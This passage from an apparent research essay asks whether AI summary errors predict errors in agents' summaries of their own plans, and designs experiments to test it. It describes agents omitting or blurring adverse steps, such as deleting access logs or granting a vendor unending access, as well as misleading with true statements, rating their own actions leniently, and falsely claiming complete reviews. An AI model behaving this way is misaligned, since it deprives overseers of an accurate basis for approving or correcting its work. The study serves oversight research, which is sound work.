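| Every patient record moves | Nothing about the patients gets left behind | The logs of who opened their files do not move |
| Two backups, and a way back to the old server | The clinic can undo the whole weekend | Step 17 deletes the logs, which neither backup holds |
| Everyone has a named account | Only staff can open records | The vendor has an account too |
| The agent frees up space, and the vendor stands by | Routine tidying and a support line | A permanent deletion, and access with no end date |

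The summary has no additions, no mixed-up entities and no late errors. It mentions both adverse items too vaguely for her to recognize either. This kind of vagueness was the most common loss in Xu and colleagues' reports. The summary also describes the move as safe and reversible, which is what she expected.

Lack of space does not explain the vagueness. The last sentence has 21 words, and a specific version would have needed only 22: "The plan permanently deletes the record of who has opened patients' files, and gives an outside company access that does not end." That version would probably have made her stop and ask about both the deletion and the access.

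Models can mislead with true statements, as the review that "enumerated and compiled" 221 modules did. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), models rewrote companies' climate disclosures to look greener, sometimes with instructions to keep the length and the facts unchanged. In several cases, they replaced useful information with platitudes or clear descriptions with jargon. They also invented figures despite being told to keep the facts unchanged, so a model that tries to mislead using only true statements will sometimes add false ones. Those models were told to flatter, but the clinic's agent could produce the same four sentences just by describing each step in the cheerful, general terms that proposals normally use.

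### When the planner far exceeds its reader

If the planner is far more capable than the manager, as Herd's proposal for artificial general intelligence would eventually require, mixed-up entities and late errors should become rarer still, since they reflect limits of skill. Additions may also become rarer, since a small model produced most of the outside facts that *HALoGEN* found. Dropped qualifiers may not. Newer models tended to generalize more than older ones in the study of scientific abstracts, and a stronger planner may write plans with more conditions than a reader can follow, which would give it more to simplify.

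Omissions should increase as planners improve if the summary stays the same length. If the planner foresees ten consequences that the manager would want to know about, and the summary has room for five, it can include half. A better planner might foresee 50, and the same summary could include only a tenth. The manager's questions would also help less. She can ask whether anyone outside the clinic keeps access because she knows what access is, but she cannot ask about a risk she has never thought of.

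A more capable planner would also know the manager better. It could use that knowledge to report the five of the 50 consequences that would matter most to her, and this summary might serve her better than any a weaker system could write. It could also use that knowledge to choose the five true statements that would make her most comfortable. Which it does depends on what training has rewarded, so greater ability alone does not determine the effect on drift and on decisive details. Rejected alternatives become harder to report in either case, because a short sentence may not be able to explain why the planner rejected an option that the manager would not understand.

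Herd's original check assumes that a manager can judge a short summary. If she can't, a second system could read the plan for her. Sun and colleagues tested current models on a related task, finding the decisions in an agent's session that its user should have checked. In one example, an agent deleted saved data that the user needed during a cleanup. Across 100 sessions, the best of eight models pointed to at least one of the right pieces of evidence only 61% of the time. A stronger second system would presumably do better, and comparing a summary with a plan is easier than searching a long session. But the second system would still have to tell the manager what it found in a few sentences, so it would also have to choose what to leave out.

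## How to test whether one kind of error predicts the other

Most of the evidence for these predictions comes from different models doing different jobs. Nobody seems to have measured how well the same models summarize both documents and their own plans. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as a successful prediction.

### Three senses of "predict"

Errors in document summaries could predict errors in self-summaries in three senses:

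- *The same rate.* On average, models make as many errors in one task as in the other.
- *The same mix.* Omissions, unsupported claims and other errors occur in the same proportions.
- *The same ranking.* The models that make the fewest errors in one task also make the fewest in the other.

Any one of these can be true without the other two. The table shows invented error counts per 100 summaries for two models. The top row gives the counts for their document summaries, and each later row gives a different possible result for their summaries of their own plans.

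| | Model A: omissions + unsupported claims | Model B: omissions + unsupported claims | Average errors | Share that are omissions | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summaries | 15 + 5 | 30 + 10 | 30 | 75% | A |
| Self-summaries, only the rate holds | 10 + 30 | 5 + 15 | 30 | 25% | B |
| Self-summaries, only the mix holds | 60 + 20 | 30 + 10 | 60 | 75% | B |
| Self-summaries, only the ranking holds | 1 + 3 | 2 + 6 | 6 | 25% | A |

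The rate here is an average over models. If each model kept its own rate, the ranking would carry over automatically.

The relevant sense of "predict" depends on the decision. A clinic choosing between two agents needs the ranking. A manager deciding how closely to check one agent needs the error rate, and a developer designing an approval form needs the mix of errors. All three would want separate figures for adverse items, because an overall rate can hide errors in them.

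### A crossed experiment

A crossed experiment varies two factors independently, which shows the effect of each alone and of both together. Here the factors would be whose plan the model summarizes and whether the model has a stake in its approval. The plan could be:

- the model's own, in the conversation in which it wrote the plan
- the same text in a new conversation, labeled as someone else's plan
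- another model's plan for the same job

In the version with a stake, the instructions say that the model's task counts as finished only if the manager approves the plan. In the version without one, they say that the clinic will file the summary and the work will go ahead regardless. This makes six conditions. The condition in which the model summarizes another model's plan without a stake is an ordinary document summary task, so it serves as the baseline.

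Every plan needs adverse items that the researchers know about in advance. They could build these into the job, for example by stating that the new system cannot import access logs and that the old server must be empty by Monday. Most planners would then plan to delete the logs. For comparison, the researchers would also list ordinary items that the manager needs just as much.

Smyth and colleagues show one way to check such items. Before testing agents on file reviews, they confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each planted defect, stopped reporting the defect once they removed it, and needed every file on their list to find it. An equivalent check for plans is to show a model only the step and ask whether the manager would want to know about it.

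The main score would be the share of adverse items that a summary omits or mentions too vaguely for the manager to recognize. Asking the model about each missing item afterwards would separate capacity errors from selection errors.

Another score would count unsupported claims by comparing each sentence of the summary with the plan. AI models can make most of these comparisons, but people should check a sample. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, two AI readers looked for permissions and restrictions that the record did not support. The paper's author then labeled 60 of the items without seeing the AI labels, and marked six of the seven that both AI readers had confirmed, plus 12 that they had not.

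### Reconstruction as a score

A third score would measure how much of the plan a reader can reconstruct from the summary alone. Researchers could write questions about the plan and give them to three readers, one who knows only the original request, one who also has the summary, and one who has the whole plan:

reconstruction = (score with summary − score with request only) / (score with plan − score with request only)

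If the reader with the summary answers 70% of the questions correctly, the reader with only the request answers 50%, and the reader with the plan answers 95%, the result is (70 − 50)/(95 − 50), or about 0.44. Subtracting the request-only score corrects for answers anyone could guess, such as that a migration plan includes a backup.

The result also depends on how the reader reasons. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) treated a summary as a set of examples of what an agent does in a simulated world, and scored it by how well a reader could predict the agent's actions in other situations. The study simulated two kinds of reader. One assumed that the agent would act as it had in similar situations. The other worked out what the agent was trying to achieve, then predicted what it would do to get there. Summaries chosen for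 one kind of reader generally worked badly for the other. The first kind predicted actions more accurately in simulated HIV treatment, and the second did so in a grid maze. In a further experiment, 147 people appeared to reason differently in the two settings.

An AI reader that knows a lot about data migration might reconstruct most of the clinic's plan from a summary when a practice manager could not, so the score should come from people like the manager, or at least from a model that researchers have compared with such people. The score also can't replace the omission score. Someone who reconstructed 38 of the 40 steps would score 95% even if the missing two were the deleted logs and the vendor's account.

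### What each result would mean

The table interprets the omission of adverse items, assuming that the rate for ordinary items stays about the same in all six conditions.

| Omission of adverse items | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| About equal in all six conditions | The document rate carries over, and neither authorship nor a stake matters much |
| Lower for the model's own plan than for the same text under another name | Having written the plan helps, as the second premise suggests |
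| Higher for the model's own plan, with or without a stake | The model is lenient toward its own work, even when approval brings it nothing |
| Higher with a stake, whoever wrote the plan | The model promotes any plan it needs approved, and a document test with a stake would reveal this |
| Higher only for the model's own plan with a stake | Selective omission that ordinary document tests would miss |
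| Different only for the other model's plan | The two models write different plans, and the difference says little about how they summarize |

These patterns concern how often errors occur. To test whether the mix of error types carries over, researchers would compare the proportions of omissions and unsupported claims across conditions. To test whether the ranking of models carries over, they would have to repeat the whole experiment with many models.

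Even if a model omitted details only when summarizing its own plan, and only when it had a stake in that plan, this would not show that it meant to mislead anyone. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that execution records show what happened but not necessarily what the agent believed when it reported. An agent may report that a safety check passed because it misread the result, or it may report this dishonestly while believing the check failed, and the two reports can be identical.

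### How many summaries the test needs

Suppose that a model omits an adverse item from 20% of its document summaries and 30% of its plan summaries. A study should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large (its *power*), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. With omission rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their average *m*, the number of summaries needed in each condition is:

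*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The two terms in the brackets come to about 1.20 and 0.51, so *n* is 1.71²/0.1², or about 293. Six conditions would take about 1,760 summaries per model.

The most interesting result, that a stake raises omission for a model's own plans but not for other plans, would need more summaries because researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own sampling error. If the omission rate is 30% for the model's own plans with a stake and 20% in the other three conditions, each condition needs about 540 summaries.

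Putting several adverse items in each plan reduces the number of summaries needed, but not in proportion to the number of items, because a summary that leaves out one item is more likely to leave out the others. With five items per plan and a correlation of 0.2 between them, about 106 summaries per condition would give as much information as 293 with one item each.

Rare errors require much larger samples to study. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, restrictions that the record did not support appeared in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's. Reliably telling these rates apart would take about 1,930 summaries from each model. A test designed to detect a ten-point difference in omissions could therefore easily miss a doubling of false permissions.

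The number of different plans matters as much as the number of summaries. In the same study's development tasks, replacing invented restrictions with neutral text reduced how often the next instance of the agent asked for confirmation, from 98% of runs to 59%. But 61 of the 64 summaries in that test came from three task templates. On new templates, the same change had little effect (the agent asked in 126 of 148 runs before and 119 after). Three hundred summaries of one migration plan would likewise be weak evidence about plans in general.

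### Experiments that come close

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarize short passages, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. People then looked for flaws in three kinds of summary: the model's own, honest ones written by people, and ones that people had written with a hidden flaw. The model's criticisms helped them find about 50% more flaws in all three kinds. In the deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without. Most of the criticisms were about missing content.

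Models could point out omissions in their own summaries when asked. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own work, even though flaws in that work were harder to find. But Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that the ability to describe a flaw was catching up with the ability to tell that a summary had one. They concluded that even large models may detect problems that they cannot or do not put into words. If so, omissions from a plan summary would include both selection errors and things the model is unable to state.

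*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent experiment, and it varies authorship in nearly the way the crossed design requires. Ten models rated the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes. The experiment varied who had produced the action and whether it appeared in the model's own earlier turn or in a message from the user. Models rated an action more favorably when it appeared as their own, and much more so when they really had produced it. In one coding test, the models' ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly in a new conversation (0.99, where 0.5 is chance), but less well when they rated code they had just written (0.89). In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own.

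Just telling a model that it had written something made little difference, typically less than half a point out of 10. The crossed experiment should therefore keep the model's own plan in the original conversation, not just label it "your plan". For the same reason, tests on fixed examples can miss the bias altogether.

A planner that underrates the risk of its own steps would probably rank them lower and leave them out of its summary more often. Khullar and colleagues did not test this, because they collected ratings rather than summaries, and they did not vary the stake in approval. The direction of such biases can also differ between models. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries more favorably than other evaluators did, while Llama 3.1 70B scored its own less favorably. An average over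 the two could show no bias.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives reasons to expect problems with the stake. Two open models played a trading assistant that had used inside information, and a manager asked whether it had received any. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favored the false answer over the true one. On average, this preference was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not already know than when the manager did. But the wording of the question had a large effect. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, and 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively.

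Shkolnikov also tried to vary whether models benefited from concealment, but could not interpret the result because checks on whether the models had noticed this incentive failed. Models might also fail to notice a stake in the manager's approval, so researchers should check by asking a separate copy of the model what happens if the manager says no. Varying what the manager already knows may work better. A good summary is most likely to mention the deleted logs when the manager doesn't know about them. If a model mentions them less often to that manager than to one who already knows, lack of space can't easily explain the omission.

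### The ranking across twelve models

Some rough evidence on the ranking already exists. The table below compares how often each of the twelve models in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews opened every file with how often it misled the user when it had not. If thorough reading went with honest reporting, models high in the first column would be low in the second.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs that misled |
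|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 94.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90.2% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85.0% |

The rank correlation between the columns, calculated here from the published counts, is about −0.35 (−0.33 without Gemini, which refused three of the five tasks). A value of −1 would mean that the more thorough model always misled less, and 0 would mean no relation. The model that touched every file more often was also the less misleading one in 39 of 64 pairs, excluding two ties, compared with the 32 expected by chance.

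Twelve models are too few to tell whether this correlation is real. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear about one time in four. The plausible range runs from about −0.8 to +0.3, so the true relation could be strong, or mild and in the opposite direction. Confirming a correlation of this size would take more than 60 models. The twelve are also not independent, since they come from seven developers and the three most misleading are all OpenAI's. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 read almost equally thoroughly but differ by 36 points in how often they misled, so a developer's training may matter more than thoroughness.

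Opening files is also only a proxy for summarizing them accurately. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and a model that reads everything can still write an inaccurate summary. Each model's incomplete runs also come from a different mix of tasks, and some tasks may lead to more false claims than others.

In the same counts, the mix of errors differs by model, so an average over models would describe neither Grok-4.6 nor Claude Opus 5. Among runs where the review was incomplete and the model misled the user, Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 54 and falsely claimed a complete review in 8, while Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in all 36.

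### Objections to the design

A model might recognize its own plan even when the plan is attributed to someone else, in which case that condition wouldn't hide who wrote it. The evidence on recognition is mixed. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read answers that each of them had written to the same questions. Every model was least uncertain about the next word when reading its own text. The effect was nearly absent in the smallest models they tested and strongest in the largest.

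Models do badly when asked directly who wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models texts and a list of the ten possible authors. The models named the right author about as often as chance (10%), and more than 90% of their answers named GPT or Claude models. Lindsey notes that earlier studies disagreed too. These findings are consistent if a model can react to its own text without being able to say that it wrote it.

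If a model recognized a disguised plan as its own, it would treat the plan like an openly labeled one, and the experiment could understate the effect of authorship. Researchers could have a third model reword each plan without changing any step, then check whether the results stay the same.

Planted items raise a different problem, because a step that researchers insert into a finished plan may stand out, and the model may mention it for that reason. A step the planner chose comes with a justification and looks normal to it. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by building the adverse item into the task, so that the planner writes the step itself. It would also help to have independent readers mark the naturally occurring adverse items in each plan before anyone sees a summary, and to report those items separately.

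The most important objection to Herd's proposal is that people can still read today's plans. A practice manager could read all 40 steps in an afternoon, so a test on such plans may be weak evidence about a planner whose reasoning nobody can follow. Researchers can imitate this gap in understanding, for example by giving an engineering plan to a reader who is not an engineer and having engineers score the summary. They can also repeat the test on successive models. A steady increase in omitted adverse items as planners improve would be a warning, but no increase would not guarantee that the next model behaves the same way.

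### What a good document-summary score tells a reviewer

If the clinic's software supplier says its model scores 95% on a test of document summaries, the manager should ask what the test measures. If it measures the share of sentences that the source supports, a summary that obscures both adverse items with true statements could score 100%. She would learn more from a test of coverage, but such a test usually measures whether the summary includes what is central to the text, and the deleted logs are not central to a migration plan.

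From a good score on document summaries, a user may reasonably infer that the model can read a document as long as the plan, and so will rarely confuse one system or date with another. She can learn more from a poor score, because a model that drops conditions from a one-page abstract will probably drop them from a plan too. If two agents have different scores, she can use the difference at most to choose between them when they are otherwise equal.

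She could also have a second model check the summary against the plan. Yang and colleagues' checker caught most of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' work reports, but it judges only the claims a report makes, so it can't detect omissions.

A small trial on the clinic's own kind of work would be more informative than any of these scores. The manager could ask the agent to plan and summarize 20 past jobs in which she knows what went wrong or what she would have objected to. If several summaries left out the objectionable step, she would learn something that no document test could have shown. If all 20 mentioned it, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 14%.
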